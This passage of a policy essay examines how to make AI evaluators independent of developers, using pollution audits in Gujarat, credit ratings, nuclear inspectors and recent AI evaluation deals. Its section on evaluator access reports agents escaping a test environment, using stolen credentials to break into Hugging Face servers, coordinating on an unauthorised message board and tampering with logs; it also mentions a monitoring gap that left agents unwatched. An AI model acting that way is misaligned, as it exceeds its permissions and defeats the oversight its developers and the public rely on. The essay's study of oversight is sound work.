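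The reports were still unreliable, as the board, the auditors and the plants all said. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

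For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test a different system. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
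2. The auditor earned a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants themselves repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these back-checks but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

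Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors can invent a reading just under the limit without testing the plant, and it doesn't attract attention.

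Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Even under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of plants as just below the particulate limit, when only 14% were.

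Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), or 28% according to Duflo and colleagues. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

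The size of this reduction is less certain than the change in reporting. Part of it comes from a few very dirty plants audited under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate roughly in half. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are real, because those plants had long records of violations. Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015.

The plants cleaned up because the board was ready to act on the reports. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. More honest AI evaluations would probably change developers' behaviour much less if no regulator, customer or insurer acted on the findings.

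### Why the parts of the package are hard to separate

Every plant under the new rules was subject to all of them, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each rule contributed. Testing the rules separately would have required more plants than the two regions had.

One hint is that the pollution auditors reported under the new rules jumped when the accuracy bonus began, although something else could have changed at the same time. Even before the bonus, these auditors were reporting more pollution than auditors under the old rules. Another hint is that, among plants under the old rules, auditors whose work the colleges had recently back-checked were more accurate, presumably because they realised they could be checked again.

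Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, auditors win business by being known as lenient, and back-checks have to counteract that incentive. Without back-checks, a plant can pay its assigned auditor on the side. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the tests, a randomly assigned auditor has the same reason to invent numbers as one chosen by the plant.

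A law that copied only the central pool might therefore not reproduce Gujarat's results. For AI, the accuracy bonus would probably be the hardest part to copy. Two colleges with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney, but capable evaluators may disagree about whether a model was trying to deceive them. Paying one evaluator for agreeing with another could reward conventional opinions. Back-checks would work better for simpler questions, such as whether the evaluator ran every test it listed or whether someone else gets the same score from a saved copy of the model.

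### Italian towns and American bonds

Two other studies help separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. Italian municipalities must have an outside auditor review their budgets. Mayors and their councils used to choose that auditor, but a 2011 law replaced their choice with a random draw from a regional register. Each town switched when its auditor's three-year term ended, so the timing had little to do with the town's finances.

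Silvia Vannutelli used this in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (2022) to compare towns that had already switched with towns that had not. After the switch, towns' surpluses and debt repayments both rose by somewhat under a tenth. The towns still paid their auditors, and the reform had nothing like Gujarat's back-checks or bonus. This suggests that taking away the client's choice of auditor helps even when the client still pays.

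The study measured what towns did with their money but didn't test whether the auditors' reports were true, and municipal accounts follow common rules that AI evaluation lacks. The reform also shows that a creator can take back a restraint it has imposed. In 2019, the Italian parliament again let councils in larger municipalities choose the chair of their audit board.

Credit ratings offer evidence on whether evaluators favor whoever pays them. American rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's ratings were higher on average while it was the only one charging issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging them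 too, its ratings rose to about the same level.

Standard & Poor's raised its ratings mainly for bonds that were expected to bring larger fees or came from weaker borrowers. This fits a conflict of interest better than the possibility that the higher ratings were sound because the agency may have learned more about companies that paid it. In this market, though, an issuer that pays the agency can usually also choose it. Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

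### What American states require

American states began to legislate on AI auditing in 2026. The table uses Kalkar and colleagues' summary of five state measures.

| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Main conditions for auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Show the state expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Register with the state by 2029 |
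| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | Be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | Win one of up to five places in a state pilot |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Show independence from the AI industry and rigorous methods |

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a version of California's SB 813 that would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, and counts the bill as failed. But Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 summary of the laws lists it as enacted, with a state agency deciding which organisations qualify as IVOs.

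California will check whether an independent verification organization (IVO) is in fact independent, but no developer has to hire one. Illinois requires large developers to get an audit, but its law names no authority to approve the auditors. A working system needs both parts, and each state could use the other's law to supply the one it lacks. For example, Illinois could accept only auditors that California had approved.

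"Financially independent" could also mean several things. It might only bar auditors from owning shares in a developer, or it might rule out any auditor that earns a large part of its income from one. Read literally, it would exclude any auditor paid by the developer it audits, so someone else would have to pay. A ban on owning shares is the easiest version for companies to accept, but it would leave the problem that Gujarat had.

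Ohio's bill would improve on most of these laws by letting the state revoke a licence if an auditor's independence is compromised. But Gujarat also had the power to remove dishonest auditors, and such a power works only if somebody notices the problem. The bill isn't law, and licensing would be voluntary.

Connecticut's pilot gives companies a reason to volunteer, because those that pass can use the result as evidence in their favour in civil cases. That benefit also makes a lenient certificate more valuable. Tirole's collusion condition implies that the more a company gains from a good report, the more it will spend to get one. A certificate that helps in court therefore needs stronger protection against collusion than one that only helps with publicity.

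None of these measures makes the change that Gujarat made. AI Frontiers notes that under the leading proposals, including the federal FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers. Gujarat's old rules were in some ways stricter than these measures. They combined compulsory audits with certification and required plants to change auditors, yet the audit reports on the dirtiest plants were still mostly false.

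### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies training or deploying frontier models:

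- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them

The order makes sense because each layer can catch failures in earlier ones. The last layer could be particularly useful if the board committee also hired the outside auditor. Since 2002, the audit committees of companies listed in the United States have had to hire the financial auditor, so that managers don't choose who checks their accounts. A board committee is still part of the company, but it has less at stake in a particular release than the executives running the project.

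The accord's main weakness is that it doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who may conduct the assessments or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A firm could therefore help a developer design its safety controls, then assess them and report that they work. The criticism is valid, even though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter qualification rules.

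Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formalising industry self-regulation, although the accord leaves open later laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord does make it embarrassing for the six companies to have no outside evaluator, and some might otherwise have put off hiring one. But a company can keep its promise by hiring an undemanding evaluator, and outsiders would find it hard to argue that it had broken its word. By the logic of Barro and Gordon's model, when a promise is this vague, concern for reputation does little to make a company choose a more demanding evaluator.

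### Anthropic and Accenture

Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had announced its own arrangement, under which Accenture will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses, and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work.

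Anthropic is open about the conflict of interest in paying its own evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A company that waited for an ideal funding system would have no evaluators in the meantime. Paying for them itself is a reasonable way to start, but this temporary arrangement could become the norm.

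Accenture's size is an argument in its favour. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, the $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. A small nonprofit that earned most of its income from one developer would have much more to lose from a report the developer disliked.

A client can be a small part of a firm's revenue and still matter a great deal to the people who serve it. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron, the energy company whose hidden debts led to its collapse the next year. This was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. More than half of the money was for work other than the audit, so a strict audit put the non-audit income at risk too.

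Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. When the companies formed their joint business group in December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. An unfavourable safety report could make Claude harder to sell, and Accenture would lose some of those sales. Changing who pays for the evaluation would not remove this conflict.

Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues argue that, by the same logic, IVOs should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. A rule against only those sales might still allow Accenture's arrangement, because Accenture sells Claude-based services mainly to other businesses. The rule would also need to cover joint ventures and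 resale agreements.

### The case for letting developers choose

The case for leaving the choice with developers is serious. Legislators and agencies usually understand frontier AI less well than the companies that build it, and detailed rules can be outdated before they take effect. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed *regulatory markets*, in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must buy oversight from them. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, favours a voluntary version. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes his proposal: developers that meet a licensed private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models.

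Supporters expect competition to improve the private bodies. An evaluator with outdated tests should lose customers to a better one, whereas a government agency might keep the same tests for years. Developers may also know which evaluators can handle difficult technical work and keep secrets. The choice has to be made quickly, too. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between model releases at the leading developers, so a six-week search would use up most of that time.

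Whether competition makes auditors more thorough depends on what their customers want. A developer that wants to find dangerous flaws before its users do will look for the most thorough evaluator, but one that mainly wants a certificate will prefer an evaluator that is quick, cheap and undemanding. In Gujarat, heavy competition among auditors pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one.

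Expertise and speed are better arguments for letting a developer choose its evaluator, but they don't require giving it the final choice. A public body could keep a list of evaluators qualified for each kind of test and assign one to each developer for a year, before anyone knows which models will be ready. The developer could object if the evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked the necessary skills. The developer could also hire any evaluator for private testing, since the conflict created by choosing its own evaluator matters most when outsiders rely on the result.

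### A compulsory fund that assigns evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar system. A law would require AI companies to pay fees in advance, on a sliding scale, into a common fund. A *fund administrator* would collect the fees, and choose and pay the evaluator for each assessment. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify. The administrator would operate within that body but have its own governance, in which neither companies nor evaluators would take part.

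Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan of the tests they intended to run. A committee with fixed-term members would reject technically inadequate bids, then compare the costs of the rest. If several evaluators qualified, they could take turns or compete. The company could challenge the choice over a documented conflict of interest or a gap in qualifications, but couldn't pick a replacement.

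Evaluators would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for a favourable report or for finding more failures. The administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it would have less reason to favour evaluators whose conclusions it liked. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block.

Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $2 million each time it assesses a certain developer. Suppose also that when the developer chooses the evaluator, a mild report gives the evaluator an 80% chance of being hired again and a harsh report a 10% chance. A harsh report then costs the evaluator 70% of $2 million, or $1.4 million, in expected profit. If an administrator instead draws one of three qualified evaluators by lot, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen next time whatever it reported, so a harsh report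 doesn't reduce its expected profit from the next assessment.

The plan is less random than this example because the committee would use its judgement. That makes it easier to match an evaluator to a difficult model, but developers and politicians could try to influence the committee. Drawing lots among the bidders that pass the technical review would reduce this risk, but only if several evaluators could do the job. For the most advanced models there may be only two or three, and a developer could keep up good relations with all of them.

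The fund also moves some power to the government. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, if a federal agency ran the fund, the president could probably dismiss the agency's head and install someone who assigned lenient evaluators to friendly companies and strict ones to others. A state agency or a nonprofit might be safer, although whoever could rewrite its rules would still have influence.

A voluntary fund would avoid some of these problems but would depend on the companies' goodwill, just as the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board depends on Meta's. Kalkar and colleagues favour a compulsory one for that reason. No state has yet passed such a scheme for AI.

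### The accounting levy

The main American model for the compulsory fee is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The SEC approves its budget, and the companies and stockbrokers whose auditors it oversees must pay it an annual fee. The PCAOB can take legal action against those that don't pay, so a company that dislikes an inspection can't respond by withholding money.

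However, the levy pays only for overseeing the auditors. Listed companies still choose their own auditors and pay them directly. Like the Gujarat scheme, the PCAOB back-checks audits, but it doesn't assign auditors at random or pay them from a central pool. Copying the PCAOB model for AI would fund inspections of evaluators' work, but evaluators would still depend on developers for their next contract.

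Inspection alone still leaves many poorly supported audit opinions, even though auditors have known for two decades that inspectors might examine their work. PCAOB staff reported that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion or had failed in some similarly serious way. The overall rate is probably lower because inspectors pick many of the riskier audits, and a poorly supported opinion may still be correct.

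Even an overseer with a protected income can lose its leaders or be threatened with abolition. In July 2025, the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left at the request of the SEC's new chair. Two months earlier, the House of Representatives had voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, though the provision didn't survive in the Senate.

Drug regulation comes closer to a pooled fund. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that support the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and they can't choose their reviewer. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets for review times with the industry. This gives companies regular influence over how fast the agency works, even though they can't buy a particular decision. An AI levy without an expiry date would give developers fewer opportunities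 for this kind of influence.

### Insurers with money at stake

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. Developers would have to insure against harm their systems cause to others, and insurers would assess the risk before setting a price. Like the developer's usual evaluator, an insurer is a private company paid by the developer, but an insurer that underestimates the danger may have to pay for an accident.

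In Tirole's terms, an insurer that hires the evaluator is a principal who wants the truth. The insurer would lose money if the evaluator hid a serious flaw, so it would have a reason to choose a careful evaluator and check its work. Developers could still shop around, but an insurer that attracted them with lax inspections and low prices would eventually lose money on the flaws it missed.

LawAI, a research institute, draws a related argument from fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the neighbours, but its owner gets none of that benefit and so spends too little on precautions. An insurer that covers most of the neighbourhood saves money when a fire doesn't spread. Similarly, an insurer covering many of the businesses that a rogue AI system might damage could gain from precautions that the developer would skip.

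The insurer has little incentive to prevent losses above its policy limit, however. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover, and the chance of an accident at least that large is 2% a year. A precaution that halves the chance saves the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so it would insist on the precaution if it cost $5 million a year. If the accident would cause $50 billion of harm, the same precaution would save society an average of $500 million a year. It would then be well worth $50 million a year, but the insurer would still refuse to spend more than $10 million.

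Insurers also lack most of the information they need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. LawAI attributes part of the difficulty to victims who kept attacks secret, which left insurers guessing how often attacks happened and what they cost.

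Some insurers would rather leave this market than carry out inspections. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If the law required insurance that nobody would sell, legislators would have to lower the required cover, have the government provide it, or stop developers from releasing models.

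An insurer that finds a flaw may not want the public to know, either. Publishing the finding could help injured people sue the developer, and the insurer would have to pay the damages. It might quietly demand a repair or raise the premium instead. This could still make the model safer, but customers and legislators wouldn't learn whether to trust it. They would need evaluators who report to someone other than the developer or its insurer.

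A pooled fund could supply some of the missing information. If evaluators assigned by the fund had to report incidents and test results in a common format, insurers could use several years of those reports to set premiums. A developer with a poor record would then pay more even if no regulator acted on the reports.

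## Access to evidence and freedom to publish

A law or a fund can stop a developer from choosing and paying its evaluator, but the developer still controls access to almost everything the evaluator needs: the unreleased model, its logs and the staff who built it. The developer usually also decides how long the evaluator has access and what it may publish. A secure budget and a head who can't be dismissed don't help an overseer much if it can't get the evidence.

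### From invitation to report

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, which worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI could have invited no one, and the public would then have had to rely mainly on the company's own account.

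OpenAI also set the scope by defining July 7–13 as the period of the incident, as Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During that week, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The investigators mostly kept to those dates, so they could say much less about what happened before or after.

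The evidence was limited too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, had to ask how OpenAI had compiled the datasets, and requested a fuller set of transcripts. The three investigators couldn't read all of this, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and used about $400,000 in computing credits. Greenblatt reports that the agents under investigation had tried to tamper with logs, which makes the lack of direct access more worrying.

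The investigators had planned two days on site but spent six, because they found gaps in early drafts and OpenAI agreed to more visits. If OpenAI had refused, they would have had to publish with the gaps or not publish at all.

Finally, OpenAI had some influence over the report. According to METR (2026), the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators also made some changes to the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

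OpenAI seems to have been fairly cooperative, but it could have given less at every stage, and the investigators had no outside body that could order it to give more. Readers also can't check the analysis against the original records. In a letter of September 2, US Representative Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested in August.

### What the developer can cut

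The terms on publication have improved since late 2025, mainly by letting evaluators say more about the restrictions on them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval to publish anything, and the contract terms were confidential. A tester denied approval could therefore have breached its contract by explaining why it had not published.

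| Engagement | What the developer can remove | What evaluators can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | Anything, because publication needs its approval | Nothing without permission |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Any non-public information beyond the scope and terms | The scope and terms, and whether important information is missing |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used its right to redact, and whether findings depend on what it removed |
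| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI can ask for redactions | The conditions and limitations of the work |

Apollo Research calls its right to explain these conditions "meta-transparency". A similar right let METR disclose that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

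Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a company speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But the details most useful to a rival may also be the ones that would most alarm the public, and an outsider can't tell whether a particular cut was made to protect trade secrets or to avoid alarm. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets.

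### The wish to be invited back

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still have a reason to be lenient. METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and if the leading developers stopped inviting an evaluator, it would have little to offer donors or recruits. Adan and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might cost them future access, even if nobody censors them.

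In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. One left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. By October, Anthropic was giving METR more access, which offers some reassurance that a developer will keep working with evaluators who find flaws. However, engineers could repair these flaws quickly. A finding that a flagship model was too dangerous to release would be a much harder test of whether a developer continues to give its critics access.

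Developers can also make the published record too favourable without influencing any evaluator. They may commission reviews mainly when they expect good results, a risk that Charnock and colleagues see in one-off assessments. Developers may also negotiate an *exit clause*, which lets them block publication. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments and find serious problems in four. If developers block three of those four, the public sees seven reports, only one of which describes serious problems. The rate of serious problems then appears to be 14% instead of 40%.

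Charnock and colleagues suggest that, where there is an exit clause, the evaluator should still be able to disclose the purpose and dates of the engagement. In this example, readers would know that three reports were missing and could assume the worst about them, so the developer would gain much less by blocking a report.

### Designing a test and being able to run it

Adan and colleagues offer the PAAI framework (power, access, adequacy and independence) for this kind of dependence. It covers who controls an evaluation, on what terms evaluators can use the resources, whether those resources are good enough for the purpose, and whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish and continue without anyone's approval.

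One framework divides power into *design authority*, which is control over what to test and how to judge the results, and *infrastructure authority*, which is control over computing power, data, funding and access to models. It was applied to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and to the roles of ten government institutes in three international joint testing exercises. Among these cases, evaluators with design authority but no infrastructure authority never had more than partial independence.

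In one 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers designed tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. They were credited as co-authors, but no document shows that Kenya ran a model. In all three exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. The EU's AI Office had the opposite problem of running tests that others had designed.

The study is small and relies on published documents, so Kenya may have been able to do more than the documents show. It also treats charitable grants as being under the evaluator's control while the funding lasts, which seems generous when a few donors support much of the field. But most of the institutes in the joint exercises came from rich countries, so lack of money can't fully explain the pattern.

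By this standard, the investigators at OpenAI were only partly independent. They had a lot of freedom in how they analysed the transcripts, but OpenAI controlled the infrastructure and had set the dates. An evaluator's freedom to choose its methods matters much less if someone else decides what it can apply them to.

### Minimum conditions for embedded evaluators

In its letter of September 18, 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum set out five minimum conditions, including independence and a range of viewpoints.

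- *Transparency.* Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. Redaction has a time limit and only protects critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- *Protection from retaliation.* Developers don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
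- *Access.* Evaluators see the same systems and data as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can speak to staff one to one.

Both of METR's 2026 engagements in the table included a right to redact any non-public information, which clearly fails the transparency condition. Mowshowitz thinks the access terms in OpenAI's November agreements may satisfy the White House accord but do not fulfill the OpenAI chief executive's pledge of employee-level access.

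Charnock and colleagues, working from similar principles, recommend that assessments run continuously, because a developer's internal systems change too fast for occasional visits to give lasting assurance. Evaluators would get information by default, and a developer that refused a request would have to explain why. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the developer would respond with a plan to carry out its recommendations. A named senior employee would be accountable for that response, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board.

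This is sensible, but it would still be voluntary for developers. A company that agrees to quarterly reports can decline to renew the agreement after a bad report.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Inspectors at American nuclear plants have legal rights to much of what AI evaluators have to negotiate for. They work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, which stations at least two at each plant. Plant owners pay for much of the NRC's work through compulsory fees, but they can't choose or dismiss the inspectors. The NRC normally limits inspectors to seven years at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff.

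Federal rules require the owner to give resident inspectors office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to regular employees' access, subject to the plant's security, radiation and safety procedures. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC publishes most inspection reports without needing the owner's approval, though it withholds sensitive security information and trade secrets.

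| | Resident nuclear inspector | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A federal agency | Usually a nonprofit or private firm |
| Source of access | Federal rules | An agreement with the developer |
| Time on site | Up to about seven years | Days to months so far, with ongoing access promised at Anthropic |
| Last word on publication | The agency | Often the developer, for non-public information |

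Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that an agency will act. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely because it wanted to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

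The comparison also has limits. Reactors of a given type change slowly, and an inspector who learns how one works can't easily use that knowledge to build a competitor. But an evaluator can give a rival a valuable research idea from an AI company in a single conversation. AI developers therefore have a stronger case for controlling what information evaluators take with them, but this doesn't strengthen the case for controlling their conclusions.

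### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

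OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this, but they give different accounts of why they were fired. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of his job, and that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had done it. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

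In a joint letter, they denied leaking to a news site concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

The public record shows that OpenAI dismissed METR's main technical contact and accuses all three of mishandling information. It doesn't show what information was involved, what OpenAI's rules said about sharing it with evaluators, or whether other employees had done the same without punishment. If Korbak gave METR something that OpenAI's procedures required him to clear first, the company could call it a breach of policy even if he saw it as doing his job. A neutral investigator who could read the messages and the policies could probably settle most of these questions.

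OpenAI kept working with METR, which it chose as an embedded assessor in November, and no public evidence links the limits on that work to the dismissals.

The dismissals could still discourage other employees, whichever account is right. An employee who hears that METR's contact lost his job, but not exactly why, may decide it is safest to give evaluators short answers. OpenAI could reduce this problem by stating in writing which information employees may give evaluators without asking first.

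Nuclear workers have clearer protection, because federal rules forbid plant owners from firing them for reporting safety problems to the NRC. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients. Legislators could add licensed evaluators to that list and still let companies punish employees who pass on secrets unrelated to safety.

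Charnock and colleagues also want to protect evaluators who tell the authorities about a serious danger they believe is going unaddressed. Neither the developer nor the evaluator's own employer, which may want to keep its access, should be allowed to retaliate. They acknowledge that it would be hard to define which information this protection should cover.

### Access by law, with an arbitrator

A legal right of access would do most to reduce evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses access. But a right to test a model does not by itself let evaluators interview staff or search records of how the company uses the model internally, and the Hugging Face investigation needed such records.

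Compulsory access would also be fairer to cooperative companies. Once an evaluator has written down a damaging finding, a court may order its disclosure. Charnock and colleagues give the example of the bank Capital One, which had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, only companies that allow them take on this risk.

A right to "all relevant information" leads to arguments about what is relevant. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that the evaluator first write a plan setting out its question, its methods and the evidence it needs. A public oversight body would check that the requests were proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an arbitration authority would make a final, binding decision. EU law has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large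 online platforms, under which the platforms can propose other ways of meeting a request.

The arbitrator would need to be quick, because leading developers release new models often. The law might give both sides a few days to argue their case and delay the release only if the developer ignored the ruling. That might be better than always delaying the release until the arbitrator decides, which would let an evaluator hold up a product by repeatedly asking for more.

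Kalkar and colleagues also want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding. Suppose a developer has logs that show a serious failure, and the evaluator can report only "problem found" or "no problem found". The developer can get "no problem found" by withholding the logs. If the evaluator can instead report that it didn't have enough evidence to judge, withholding the logs no longer leads to a clean report.

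A developer that can release its model after a finding of "insufficient evidence", but not after a failure, still has a reason to hide the logs. If a law or insurer requires a positive finding, the developer gains nothing by hiding them. But that requirement also lets the evaluator block a release by declaring that it hasn't seen enough, which is another reason to have someone else approve its requests in advance.

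### Who should read the findings

Kalkar and colleagues recommend publishing evaluation results in tiers. The developer and the oversight body would receive everything, as would a regulator or court if action were needed on the findings. A company that uses the model would learn how the model performs in the company's own setting without seeing the developer's secrets, and standards bodies would get anonymous results from many evaluations. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluator had examined, the overall result and its limitations.

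Reporting findings confidentially to an oversight body protects secrets well and would prevent a developer from hiding a finding from everyone. But the public would have to trust the oversight body, which may face its own political pressure. The detailed quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues favour would let independent experts notice weak reasoning. An evaluator could do both by publishing a detailed report and giving the oversight body the parts it had to leave out.

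The evaluator would still need editorial control under either system. A developer could correct factual errors and ask for narrow redactions, but the evaluator would decide on the wording and say whether any redaction affected its conclusions. The arbitrator could read disputed passages and decide whether they contained a genuine secret.

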